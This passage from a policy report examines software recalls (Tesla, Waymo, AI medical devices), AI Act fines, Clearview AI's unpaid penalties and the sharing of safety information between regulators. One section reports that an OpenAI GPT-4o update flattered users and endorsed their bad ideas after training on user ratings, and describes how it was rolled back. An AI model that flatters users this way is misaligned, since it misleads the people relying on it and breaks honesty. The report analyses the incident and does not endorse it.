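| Tesla recall | Type of repair | Vehicles | Repaired by the first quarterly report | Repaired by the latest report |
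|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot controls | Software | 2,031,220 | 90% | 99% |
| Air bag that may tear | Physical | 487 | 25% | 75% |
| Wrong horn pad | Physical | 91 | 21% | 73% |

The Autopilot figures come from NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), the air bag figures from *Recall Quarterly Report 24V967* (2026), which covers six quarters, and the horn pad figures from *Recall Quarterly Report 25V172* (2026), which covers five. The two physical recalls are very small, so their percentages could easily have been different. But another software recall also had a high rate. An update for unlatched hoods reached 99% of 1.8 million cars, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V554* (2026).

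A provider that hosts its AI system can fix it for every customer, because no customer has to install anything. The low response rates in consumer recalls are therefore a poor guide to hosted AI, but they are more relevant to AI in toys, household gadgets and older medical equipment.

### Tesla's Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot steers the car and controls its speed, but the driver has to keep watching the road. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, investigated Autopilot for more than two years and identified at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a role. On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall, accepting that Autopilot's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. The remedy was an update meant to strengthen those controls and keep drivers attentive.

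The update reached 90% of the cars within about four months of the filing. On 25 April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), the opening document, gives several reasons for the inquiry. The agency knew of 20 crashes after the update. Part of the remedy required owners to opt in, and drivers could easily reverse it. Tesla had also sent out other updates that seemed to address the same concerns, without including them in the recall.

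NHTSA told Tesla in a letter that in nine of the 20 crashes, the car hit something or someone ahead of it. Six involved a loss of grip on slippery roads, and in five the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering while cruise control stayed on. When the agency's engineers covered the camera that watches the driver, they found no difference in when the warnings began between the old and new software. Phil Koopman, a specialist in automated driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2024) that "Tesla tried to do the least possible remedy".

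The update may have prevented other crashes, so twenty crashes among two million cars do not show that it failed. Finding out would require comparable figures for the distance driven before and after the update. The test with the covered camera is stronger evidence, but only about when warnings begin. The 99% in the quarterly report measures only the share of cars that installed the update, so a company could reach it with an update that did nothing.

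Some remote repairs have gone better. In June 2026, NHTSA closed an investigation into failing power steering in about 376,000 Teslas, after the company carried out a recall by remote update (Quartz, 2026). It also closed an investigation into a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone, which it had linked to about 100 crashes but no injuries. According to Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026), the agency cited the low frequency and severity of the crashes and noted that Tesla had improved the software in several updates. The second case is weaker evidence that the updates worked, because the agency might have closed that investigation without them.

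### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, the robotaxi subsidiary of Google's parent Alphabet, owns its whole fleet and can update every vehicle itself, so a fault that persists after a recall cannot be due to owners who ignored the recall. The company recalled its taxis five times between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Recall | Fault | Vehicles | Repair when Waymo filed the recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Drove on while a school bus was still stopped with its lights flashing | 3,067 | Already installed |
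| April 2026 | Drove into standing water on faster roads | 3,791 | Temporary limits on driving |
| June 2026 | Entered closed construction zones on freeways | 3,871 | Temporary limits on freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Already installed |

Waymo's school-bus recall is the clearest example of a quick repair that may not have worked. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a Waymo taxi in Georgia failed to stop properly for a school bus. Waymo updated its software on 17 November and said it believed its taxis now handled such situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The school district in Austin, Texas, then reported five more incidents that month. Waymo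 filed the recall on 10 December, and NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) records that all the affected vehicles already had the new software.

Two more incidents followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, began its own inquiry. On 9 November, NHTSA opened a review of whether the update had solved the problem. Most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, according to *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026). The review has not reached a finding, but almost a year passed between the update and NHTSA's decision to review it, and the recall counted as complete during that time.

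Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After Vehicle Drove on a Flooded Road* (2026) describes how an empty Waymo taxi came to a flooded stretch of road that no car could cross on 20 April 2026. According to NHTSA, by the end of that day every affected vehicle had an interim update that tightened the limits on driving in bad weather and changed the maps. Waymo did not yet have a permanent repair. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* points out that the company could act immediately because it did not need to notify individual owners.

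An interim restriction like this lets an operator work on the repair without exposing people to the full risk. The CV company could likewise have its tool ignore employment dates while it trains a better model. The danger comes when the operator lifts the restriction. In June, NHTSA recorded that Waymo had restricted freeway driving because its taxis might enter closed construction zones at speed, a recall that Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall Because They Might Enter Freeway Construction* also covered. By October, its taxis were driving into closed freeway lanes.

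Waymo counted eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which caused a collision or an injury (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California then banned Waymo's driverless taxis from the state's freeways, and Waymo soon stopped freeway trips nationwide. Waymo issued the two latest recalls days after the ban (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The June recall had evidently not ended the problem, either because its repair was inadequate or because the November fault had a different cause.

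Waymo's taxis may be safer than ordinary cars despite five recalls in a year. The company says they have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and if that is even roughly right, taking all of them off the road would probably cause more injuries than it prevented. Restricting their use in places where they perform badly makes more sense. But the record shows that a company with complete control of its fleet, excellent data and a strong commercial interest in safety can still misjudge whether it has repaired a fault.

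### Recalls of AI medical devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee et al., JAMA Health Forum, 2025) examined 950 AI devices that the American regulator, the FDA, had authorised by November 2024. Sixty of them (6.3%) accounted for 182 recalls, about three each. The most common reasons were errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, roughly twice the rate for comparable devices in general, according to the study.

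The early timing suggests that many of these faults were already present at release. But the 43% probably exaggerates the pattern somewhat, because the FDA authorised many of the devices only recently, and a device on sale for 18 months could not yet have been recalled in its fifth year. Some of the recalls also concern hardware, such as a fault in a scanner that contains AI.

Most of the recalled devices had no reported clinical validation, meaning no published test of how they performed with patients. Better testing beforehand might have caught some of the faults, though the study can't prove this, since devices without such tests may differ in other ways. The recall rate of 6.3% may also understate how many devices work poorly, since a loss of accuracy can go unnoticed for years.

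### Two removals of general-purpose models

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model most people used in ChatGPT at the time. The new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas, a fault known as sycophancy, and users posted examples over the weekend. On Sunday 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users, so few physical products have ever been corrected as quickly and on such a scale.

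OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. Among other changes, the company had begun to train the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which tend to favour agreement. The update did well on standard tests, and a trial with a small group of users suggested that they liked it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

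No authority ordered the rollback. It was fast because the fault was obvious to ordinary users, the company wanted to correct it, and engineers could restore a working older version. If every version has the fault, the provider has nothing to go back to and must either train a new model or switch the system off.

The second removal came on 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. Lawfare describes the episode in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). Customers who had built products on either model could not use it for 19 days.

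This action rested on export controls, not product-safety law. Export controls restrict which goods and technology may go abroad or to foreign nationals, and the government can apply them without showing that a product has a defect. American law also exempts such decisions from most of the usual rules on administrative procedure and judicial review. The episode shows that a government with the legal power can quickly make hosted frontier models unavailable. It is weak evidence of how fast a European authority could do so under the slower procedures of the AI Act. It is also a poor model for such an authority to follow, because a company that doesn't know which fault to correct can't show that it has corrected it.

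### Do easy updates make recall more effective?

Besides its reach and speed, there is a good argument that remote repair encourages honesty, because companies have less reason to deny a fault if they can correct it cheaply. General Motors employees knew for about a decade that a faulty ignition switch could shut off a car's engine and disable its air bags. The company did not begin to recall the cars until 2014, and its compensation fund eventually linked the fault to 124 deaths. A CV company that can repair its tool overnight is more likely to admit the bias than one that would have to send technicians to 300 offices.

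Reach alone does not protect anyone, however. If a recall repairs a share *r* of the products and the repair removes a share *e* of the risk, it removes *r* × *e* of the total. Suppose a new part removes 95% of the risk and reaches 75% of owners, while a software update reaches 99% but removes only half the risk:

new part: 0.75 × 0.95 ≈ 71%

software update: 0.99 × 0.50 ≈ 50%

The update has to remove at least 72% of the risk to match the new part. Engineers can usually check whether a new horn pad works by pressing it, but they need many trials to check a change in how a car responds to school buses or how a model treats career gaps.

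Verifying a repair can also take much more evidence than finding the fault. In the earlier example, 49 pairs of CVs were enough to detect a four-point penalty for career gaps. If the company says it has removed the penalty, an authority may want to detect a remaining difference as small as one point. That requires

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 10² ÷ 1² = 784 pairs.

Testing a repair is easy for a CV tool, which can score 784 pairs in minutes, but much harder for a robotaxi. By the rule of three, showing that a taxi fails in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters with school buses takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Waymo filed its recall 23 days after the update. Simulations can supply more trials, but these are useful only if the simulated buses cause the same mistakes as real ones.

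The ease of updating software can also spread new faults. On 19 July 2024 the security firm CrowdStrike sent a defective update to computers running Windows. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million machines had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. An AI provider that rushes out a correction to every customer at once takes a similar risk. The correction could remove a hiring tool's penalty for career gaps but introduce one for older applicants, and the provider would not notice if it tested only for the original fault. Releasing the correction in stages lowers this risk but leaves some people exposed to the old fault for longer, so it makes most sense when the provider can restrict the faulty function in the meantime.

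The effect on care before release is harder to measure. The earlier bias test costs €50,000 and cuts the chance of serious harm from 10% to 2%. If a physical recall would cost €5 million, the test saves the company €400,000 on average. If an update would cost €50,000, the test saves only €4,000, so the company has no financial reason to run it unless it also expects to lose customers or pay compensation or a fine. The harm to people affected before the correction is the same in both cases.

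OpenAI's decision to release the sycophantic update and the early recalls of medical devices are consistent with the idea that companies test less because they can update easily, but neither proves it. OpenAI may instead have trusted the wrong tests. Frequent small releases are also arguably safer than rare large ones, since each changes less and engineers can trace a fault more quickly.

Easy updates probably make recall more effective for visible, easily tested faults, such as an inadequate warning label in an app. For rare or statistical faults, the difficulty mostly shifts from reaching the product to proving that the repair works. An authority can therefore treat an update as the start of a correction. It could require the provider to state in advance which test would show that the repair has failed, keep the old version for comparison, and report results after a month of use. It could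 then repeat the test itself before closing the case.

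## Fines and deterrence

Because software updates are cheap, companies may have less reason to test products before release. Fines can restore some of that reason. The AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of worldwide turnover. How well fines deter depends on how likely a fine is, how close it comes to the maximum, and whether anyone can collect it.

### The penalty scale

Article 99 sets three maximum fines for breaches involving AI systems, and Article 101 sets a separate maximum for providers of general-purpose models. The table is based on the amended text in Osborne Clarke's copy of the Act.

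| Breach | Maximum fine | Does a smaller firm get the lower of the two figures? |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher | Small and medium-sized firms only |
| Breach of the listed duties of providers, deployers and others | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | Yes, including small mid-caps |
| Incorrect or misleading answer to an authority's request | €7.5 million or 1%, whichever is higher | Yes, including small mid-caps |
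| Breach by a provider of a general-purpose model | €15 million or 3%, whichever is higher | No |

The top tier of fines now also covers AI apps that undress people in photographs. The ban on these apps took effect on 2 December 2026, and *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission was already asking Google, Apple and Meta how such apps reach users through their platforms.

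Small mid-caps are firms too large to meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized enterprise but with fewer than 750 employees. For one with a turnover of €100 million, the Omnibus cut the maximum fine for most breaches from €15 million to €3 million. For a small CV company with a turnover of €10 million, the maximum is €300,000. A model developer of the same size could in theory be fined €15 million under Article 101, which is more than its annual turnover. However, the Act requires every fine to be proportionate, and Article 101 applies only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently. The Commission has been able to impose these fines since 2 August 2026. Refusing a request for information is enough to incur one (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*).

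The list of duties that carry the 3% maximum fine does not expressly include Articles 72 and 73, which cover monitoring and incident reporting. An authority can still fine a provider that has no monitoring system or reporting procedure, because Article 17 requires both as part of quality management. But if a provider has a good procedure and ignores it when its tool harms someone, the maximum fine may depend on national law. The 3% maximum does apply to an employer that uses an AI tool and conceals a serious incident, because the list includes the duties of deployers.

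The AI Office, by contrast, can fine a company it supervises under Article 75c for breaching any applicable provision, listed or not. A model developer that hides a bias in its own CV screener therefore risks a fine of 3% of its turnover, while the risk for a company that builds the same tool on someone else's model may differ from country to country.

The European Union's Omnibus also lets the AI Office impose periodic penalty payments on a company that refuses an inspection, ignores a formal demand for information, or fails to carry out an order or a binding commitment. These can reach 5% of the company's average daily turnover for each day of delay, or about €274,000 a day for a company with an annual turnover of €2 billion. It is doubtful whether the Commission can impose periodic payments on a provider of a general-purpose model, because Article 101 mentions them in its rules for setting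 the amount but expressly authorises only fines.

The AI Office's power to reclaim its costs matters most for small firms. If ten officials spend a year on a case and each costs €100,000, the bill is €1 million. A company with a turnover of €2 billion would hardly notice, but for the small CV company the bill would be more than three times the maximum fine. Fines go into the EU's general budget, so the Office doesn't gain from imposing large ones.

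The maximum fine under South Korea's AI Basic Act is 30 million won, less than €20,000, whatever the company's turnover. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the EU's maximum of 3% of turnover is €60 million, more than 3,000 times as high. The Korean science ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year after the Korean law took effect in January 2026. The fine gives a large company almost no reason to comply, though Korean companies may still do so because they want public contracts or fear bad publicity.

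### When a breach pays

The economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968) treats potential offenders as people who weigh what they gain from an offence against the punishment they expect. On this view, a company gains from a breach if

*s* > *pF* + *L*,

where *s* is what it saves each year by breaking the rule, *p* is the yearly probability of a fine, *F* is the size of the fine, and *L* covers other expected losses, such as compensation or lost customers.

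Suppose a provider with a turnover of €2 billion saves €2 million a year by not monitoring its systems properly. Its maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €60 million. Leaving other losses aside, a fine at the maximum deters the company only if the yearly probability is above

€2 million ÷ €60 million ≈ 3.3%.

If the authority imposes a tenth of the maximum, €6 million, the probability has to exceed 33%.

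Even the lower threshold is hard to reach. In the earlier example, a country's five specialists could check about 33 of 1,000 high-risk systems a year. If they chose at random, each system would have a 3.3% chance of being checked. The company would therefore break even only if every check found the breach and led to the maximum fine. Complaints, whistleblowers and incident reports can raise the probability for a particular company, but raising it from 3.3% to 33% would be difficult.

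Experience with data protection suggests that fines near the maximum will be uncommon. Ireland fined Meta €1.2 billion in 2023, about 1% of the company's turnover, although the law allowed up to 4%. GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Clearview AI* ranks a fine of €5.2 million as the 65th largest of 3,059, so only about 2% of the recorded fines were larger, partly because many of the companies fined were small. The Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic were still at an early stage in December 2026, so it may not fine a model developer for some time.

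Delay weakens the deterrent further. According to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026), Ireland's data-protection regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in fines, but companies have paid barely €20 million. A court must confirm each fine before it is payable. Much of the rest may still be paid, but a company that pays six years late can use the money in the meantime. At a return of 8% a year, a €60 million fine due in six years costs the company about €38 million in today's money, which raises the necessary probability from 3.3% to 5.3%. Delay should weaken the AI Office's fines less, because a company that challenges a Commission fine in court normally has to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee.

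Other losses can matter more than the fine. If an authority that finds the breach also stops sales of the product for two months, the company might lose €20 million in addition to a fine of €6 million, a tenth of the maximum. Detection would then cost it €26 million, and the probability of detection needed to deter the breach would drop from 33% to about 8%.

For small firms this effect is even stronger. Suppose the small CV company saves €50,000 a year by not testing for bias. A fine at a tenth of its maximum is €30,000, so the company would still save money even if it were caught every year. But if an order to correct the tool also drove away a tenth of its customers, who bring in €1 million a year, a 5% chance of detection would be enough to cancel out the saving. Raising the maximum fine for small firms would deter them less than one would expect from the figures, since a company can't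 lose more than it owns.

Periodic payments can deter a company from defying an order. In the main example, defiance saves the company about €5,500 a day, but the AI Office can charge it up to 50 times that amount, so it has no financial reason to defy the order. The payments don't help detect unknown breaches.

Becker's condition best describes a company that knows the rule and breaks it to save money. Many companies obey rules without calculating, and others break rules they have never thought about. The Dutch inspectors who examined device makers' monitoring mostly found neglect. A visit from an inspector might change a neglectful company's behaviour without a fine.

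### What inspections changed in California and Gujarat

California's workplace-safety regulator inspects some firms in high-injury industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these firms with 409 similar firms that were eligible but not chosen. Relative to the other firms, the inspected firms' injury rates fell by 9.4% (95% confidence interval 2.1% to 17.7%) and their injury costs fell by 26% (8.3% to 51.3%). The study found no evidence that the inspected firms lost jobs or sales, or were more likely to close.

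The study is not quite a randomised trial because the researchers did not have the list from which the regulator had drawn the names, according to the US Department of Labor's review of *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*. They instead matched each inspected firm with an uninspected one in the same industry and region, and compared how the two groups changed between 1996 and 2006. Injuries had followed similar trends in both groups before the inspections, which supports the result, but the department rates the causal evidence as moderate because the groups may have differed in other ways.

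J-PAL's *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* describes another experiment with polluting plants in Gujarat, which gave a more discouraging result. Officials normally chose which plants to inspect, but the researchers randomly assigned 481 of 960 highly polluting plants to receive extra inspections and used the other 479 as a comparison. Each plant in the first group was due one inspection in the first quarter and had a 66% chance of another in each later quarter, or about three a year. This more than doubled the number of inspections.

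*The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than the visits officials chose themselves. Left to their own judgement, officials inspected half of the plants less than once a year and might visit those they expected to be dirtiest ten times. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections that officials targeted reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones, even though their information about it was poor.

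Several differences probably explain why random inspections had a larger effect in California than in Gujarat. The Californian firms had not been inspected in the previous two years, so they could learn something new from a visit, while many plants in Gujarat already knew the inspectors. Employers also benefit from preventing injuries, through lower insurance costs and fewer absences, and a missing machine guard is often cheap to replace. A factory that cleans its emissions pays for the work, while its neighbours get most of the benefit. The Gujarat regulator also had severe powers, such as closing a plant or cutting off its electricity, but used them selectively, so an extra inspection may have barely raised a moderate polluter's risk of punishment. Neither study tested these explanations against each other.

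If the company has never looked for bias in the CV tool, an inspection could inform it, as in California, and it might correct the tool at once. But rejected applicants bear the harm, as the neighbours do in Gujarat, so regulators need a credible threat to make a company remove a bias that it knows about and finds expensive to fix.

The Gujarat result also suggests that random checks, though they measure how well self-certification works, may be a poor way to reduce harm. If targeted checks achieve three times as much, an authority that does 33 checks a year and chooses eight of them at random loses about 16% of the effect it would have had by targeting them all. That loss seems acceptable in return for a reliable estimate of the failure rate. It may be smaller at first, because a new AI authority has no record of past offenders to guide its choices.

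### Clearview AI and fines that nobody collects

Clearview AI, an American company, has copied billions of photographs from the internet and sells police forces a tool for finding a face among them. European authorities have repeatedly found that it broke data-protection law.

| Country | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | More than £7.5 million, still in dispute |
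| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 and 2023 | €20 million, then €5.2 million |
| Austria | 2023 | An order to delete the complainant's data, but no fine |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million, and four orders backed by further penalties |

Clearview's fines within the EU add up to €95.7 million. *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon with the Italian outlet IrpiMedia, found that the company had paid none of this by April 2025.

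France added its second penalty because it had seen no proof that Clearview had obeyed the first decision, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview has a regulatory friend in Austria*. The additional fine had no visible effect either. The Dutch orders described in EDPB's *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview* work like periodic payments, and they are also weak if nobody can collect the money.

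Collection fails at several stages. Clearview appears to have no office in the EU and no assets there to seize. It never appointed the European representative that the law requires, so authorities have struggled even to deliver their decisions. Solomon obtained a Greek consular document recording that nobody from the company came to collect the notice in New York. Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that Italy's regulator asked the US Federal Trade Commission for help notifying the company. No treaty obliges the United States to enforce such fines, and American courts generally don't collect penalties for foreign governments.

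Clearview argues that European law doesn't apply to it because it has no customers or place of business in the EU. It has had some success with a similar argument in Britain. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, reports that a tribunal ruled in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction over the company. A higher tribunal partly reversed this ruling in October 2025, and the Court of Appeal heard Clearview's challenge a year later. The dispute over jurisdiction has lasted more than four years, and if the regulator wins, it will still face the problem of collecting the money in America.

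Under Becker's condition, deterrence depends on the fine a company expects to pay. If there is no chance of collecting the fine, raising the maximum does not increase deterrence, however likely the authority is to find the breach. Greek officials told Solomon that they had imposed the largest possible fine for its symbolic value and did not expect to receive it.

Authorities have therefore tried to put pressure on Clearview's users and directors. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face large penalties for using Clearview, and investigated whether Clearview's directors were personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian campaign group noyb filed a criminal complaint that could expose executives to prison, according to Reuters' *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025). A director who wants to travel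 to Europe may take the threat of prison more seriously than a fine on the company.

Most AI providers are easier to reach than Clearview. A foreign company that sells a CV-screening tool to 300 European employers earns income there, and an authority can order it to stop selling the tool and tell its customers to stop using it. The large model developers also have offices in the EU. The closest parallel to Clearview under the AI Act would be a developer abroad that publishes a model's weights for free and earns nothing in Europe. The Act requires foreign providers of high-risk systems, and of many general-purpose models, to appoint a representative in the EU, but data-protection law already had a similar rule and Clearview ignored it.

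### How heavy fines can discourage reporting

The control loop depends on companies reporting their own faults, and a company that expects a fine for what it reports has a reason to stay silent. Suppose the provider with a turnover of €2 billion discovers a breach that would cost it a fine of €6 million. If it reports the breach, the authority fines it with a probability of 50%. If it stays silent, the authority finds out and fines it with a probability of 10%. The expected cost is

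€6 million × 0.5 = €3 million if it reports, and

€6 million × 0.1 = €0.6 million if it doesn't.

The company saves €2.4 million by staying silent. With a fine of €60 million it would save €24 million, so a heavier fine increases the reward for hiding a breach. A heavier fine also gives companies a stronger reason to avoid breaches, but it does harm when the breach has already happened or when the company broke the rules without knowing it.

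Burnat and Davidson find that vendors in their model also limit transparency once they expect it to add more in fines than in sales. They suggest that the regulator use incident reports as evidence, and that liability be tied to the harm itself so that it does not depend on how open the vendor is. Applying such liability to the CV tool would still require someone to measure how many applicants it wrongly rejected.

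One remedy is to reduce fines for companies that come forward. In the example, the authority would have to cut the fine by more than 80% for reporting to cost less than staying silent. This percentage is the same whether the fine is €6 million or €60 million, because it depends only on the two probabilities. If whistleblowers and testing raised the chance of discovery from 10% to 25%, a discount of just over 50% would be enough.

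Such a discount need not weaken deterrence. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994) that an authority can set the fine for companies that report their own breaches slightly below the average penalty for staying silent. In the example, a company that reports would pay just under €0.6 million with certainty. It faces almost the same expected penalty when it decides whether to break the rule, and the authority learns about the breach without having to search for it.

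The US Environmental Protection Agency waives the punitive part of a fine if a company finds a violation through its own systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days, corrects it promptly and meets several other conditions. The agency can still collect what the company saved by breaking the rule. An AI authority could likewise collect the €2 million a year that the provider saved on monitoring, so that complying late is never cheaper than complying from the start.

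European competition law offers full immunity to the first member of a cartel that reports it. This works partly because each member fears that another will confess first. An AI provider usually has no accomplice, so the pressure to report would have to come from employers and staff who might report the fault first. Limiting leniency to providers that report before anyone else does would use that pressure.

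The other remedy is a separate penalty for failing to report. In the example, without any leniency, this penalty would have to exceed €24 million to make reporting worthwhile, because the authority would impose it only if it discovered the breach. With a 50% discount for reporting, €9 million would be enough. Such penalties already exist elsewhere, as when Cruise paid penalties mainly for what it left out of its reports.

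The AI Act contains only parts of these remedies. Under Article 99, authorities must take into account, where appropriate, whether the company reported the breach itself and how well it cooperated. But the article sets no specific discount, so a company can't predict how reporting will affect its fine. Article 101 does not mention self-reporting, although it requires the Commission to consider a model provider's commitments. The Act also sets no specific penalty for staying silent. Without new legislation, national authorities could publish a fixed discount for prompt reports. Governments could also set an explicit penalty for concealment in their national rules.

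Fining companies for not reporting known faults gives them a reason not to look for faults, as does the reporting duty itself. Authorities therefore also need to fine companies for failing to monitor their tools, even when nobody has proved that a tool is biased. A failure to monitor is much easier to establish than what a company knew on a given day, because an official can ask for the monitoring plan and last month's figures.

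## Sharing newly found risks and updating the requirements

Suppose the CV company admits the bias against career gaps, corrects its tool and pays a reduced fine. Other companies may still be selling tools with the same fault, because they trained them on similar hiring records. They will fix it only if somebody tells them what the CV company learned, or if the requirements change so that every provider has to test for it.

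### Four flows of information

Information about a fault can pass between authorities, from a provider to its deployers, between competing providers, and to the public. The AI Act creates channels for all of these except exchanges between competing providers.

| Who informs whom | Legal channel | What they share | What they may hold back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorities inform one another | Article 73(11) notices, the ICSMS database, Safety Gate alerts | Incidents, test reports, measures | Quick checks, and information that another law protects |
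| A provider informs its deployers | Instructions for use, notices of corrective action | Known risks, the fact of a correction | Causes, near misses, other customers' results |
| Competing providers inform one another | None in the Act, only voluntary agreements | Whatever the companies agree on | Most faults |
| Authorities and providers inform the public | EU database, Safety Gate portal, published decisions | Registrations, recalls, penalties | Incident reports, test data, trade secrets |

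### What authorities tell one another

National authorities pass reports of serious incidents on to the Commission under Article 73(11) of the AI Act, using a procedure from the 2019 market surveillance rules. The procedure has them describe the product, its supply chain, the risk and the measures taken. This suits a toaster that an authority has already banned, but it suits a CV-screening tool less well while the company is still looking for the cause of the tool's bias, because there may be no measure to describe yet.

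Authorities share case details through a database, the Information and Communication System for Market Surveillance (ICSMS). European Union market surveillance rules require an authority that has checked a product in depth to enter its test reports, the measures it took, the company's corrective action and any readily available reports of injuries. All other market surveillance authorities can read these entries, and the public can see key information through a separate interface.

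The duty to enter results covers only in-depth checks. An official who tests a tool with ten pairs of CVs and sees nothing suspicious may leave no record, since entering other results is optional. Ten pairs are too few to rule out a problem, but if the results had been recorded, colleagues abroad could have added ten pairs of their own.

The gap is different for systems that the AI Office supervises. Their providers report incidents to the Office, which must promptly inform the authority of the country where the provider or its representative is based. If a model developer based in Ireland sells a CV screener that disadvantages women in France, the Irish authority will hear of the incident. The amended Article 75 does not guarantee that the French authority will, even though it supervises the French employers that use the screener. The Office can still inform the French authority, and probably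 should.

### Confidentiality and the limits on reuse

Article 78 of the AI Act requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, investigations and security interests. Authorities may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it afterwards. The article does not restrict warnings or the exchange of information between authorities. The French authority can therefore tell its counterparts that the CV tool penalises career gaps and explain how it tested this, but it can't publish the company's training data. Regulators outside the EU may receive confidential information only under a confidentiality arrangement.

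Stricter limits apply when officials want to use information collected under one law to enforce another. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The Commission enforces both the DSA and the AI Act against AI on those platforms. The European Union wrote in a recital to the Omnibus that officials should use information from one law to enforce the other "only provided the undertaking agrees". A recital is not binding by itself, but Article 75a(8) is binding, and it allows the AI Office to use information collected under that article only for the AI Act.

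Suppose a platform gives the Commission's DSA officials an internal test showing that its image generator undresses people in photographs. The AI Office is also part of the Commission, but if it follows the recital, it must either get the company's consent to rely on the test or request the document again under the AI Act. In competition cases, the EU's Court of Justice has let authorities treat such information as a reason to open a new inquiry, though not as evidence in it. If the court took the same view here, the consent requirement would mainly cause delay.

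A fair argument for the restriction is that a company that knows what its answers can lead to can defend itself properly and may answer more openly. But asking for the same facts twice delays action while the harm continues. Where both laws clearly apply, officials could avoid much of this delay by requesting the facts under both from the start.

### What deployers and the public learn

Article 20 requires a provider to tell its deployers about a corrective action, but does not prescribe how. The CV company could tell its customers that it had "improved scoring consistency", and an employer that read this would have no reason to look again at the applicants it rejected in the spring.

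The rules for consumer goods are stricter. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988* (2023), on general product safety, requires companies to directly contact every affected customer they can identify. The recall notice must describe the hazard clearly and avoid words that play down the risk, such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". A similar rule for AI could require the provider to state which versions had the fault, the dates when they had it, whom it affected and what the deployer should do about past decisions.

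Firms that adapt another company's system have a stronger right to information. If a recruitment agency turns a general-purpose chatbot into a CV screener, the agency becomes the provider of a high-risk system. The chatbot's original provider must then tell it about "known limitations and failure modes", and since the Omnibus a breach of this duty can cost up to 3% of turnover. The duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and cautious providers will probably say so in their terms of use.

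The public gets the least information about newly found risks. The EU database shows whether most Annex III systems are on the market or have been recalled, but it contains no incident reports. For consumer goods, Regulation 2023/988 in principle gives everyone access to information on the product's identity, the risk and the measures taken. An applicant rejected by the CV tool has no equivalent way to look up incident reports about it. Publishing every report at once would expose companies to unproven accusations and discourage them from reporting. Publishing a short account when an investigation ends would avoid most of these problems and let researchers run the same test on competing tools.

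### Safety Gate's record

Safety Gate is the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products other than food and medicines. It links the 30 countries of the European Economic Area. A national authority must report a measure against a serious risk in the system within four working days. The Commission then has four working days to check the notice and send it to the other countries, which must report any action they take.

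According to the European Commission's *Commission's 2025 Safety Gate Report shows increased action against dangerous products* (2026), authorities sent 4,671 alerts in 2025, the most since the system began in 2003 and 13% more than in 2024. They also reported 5,794 follow-up actions, an increase of 35%. That makes

5,794 ÷ 4,671 ≈ 1.24 follow-up actions per alert,

compared with about 1.04 the year before. With 29 other countries receiving each alert, this seems low. But many products are on sale in only a few countries, and an authority that searches its shops and finds nothing has no measure to report. The rise is a better sign than the level.

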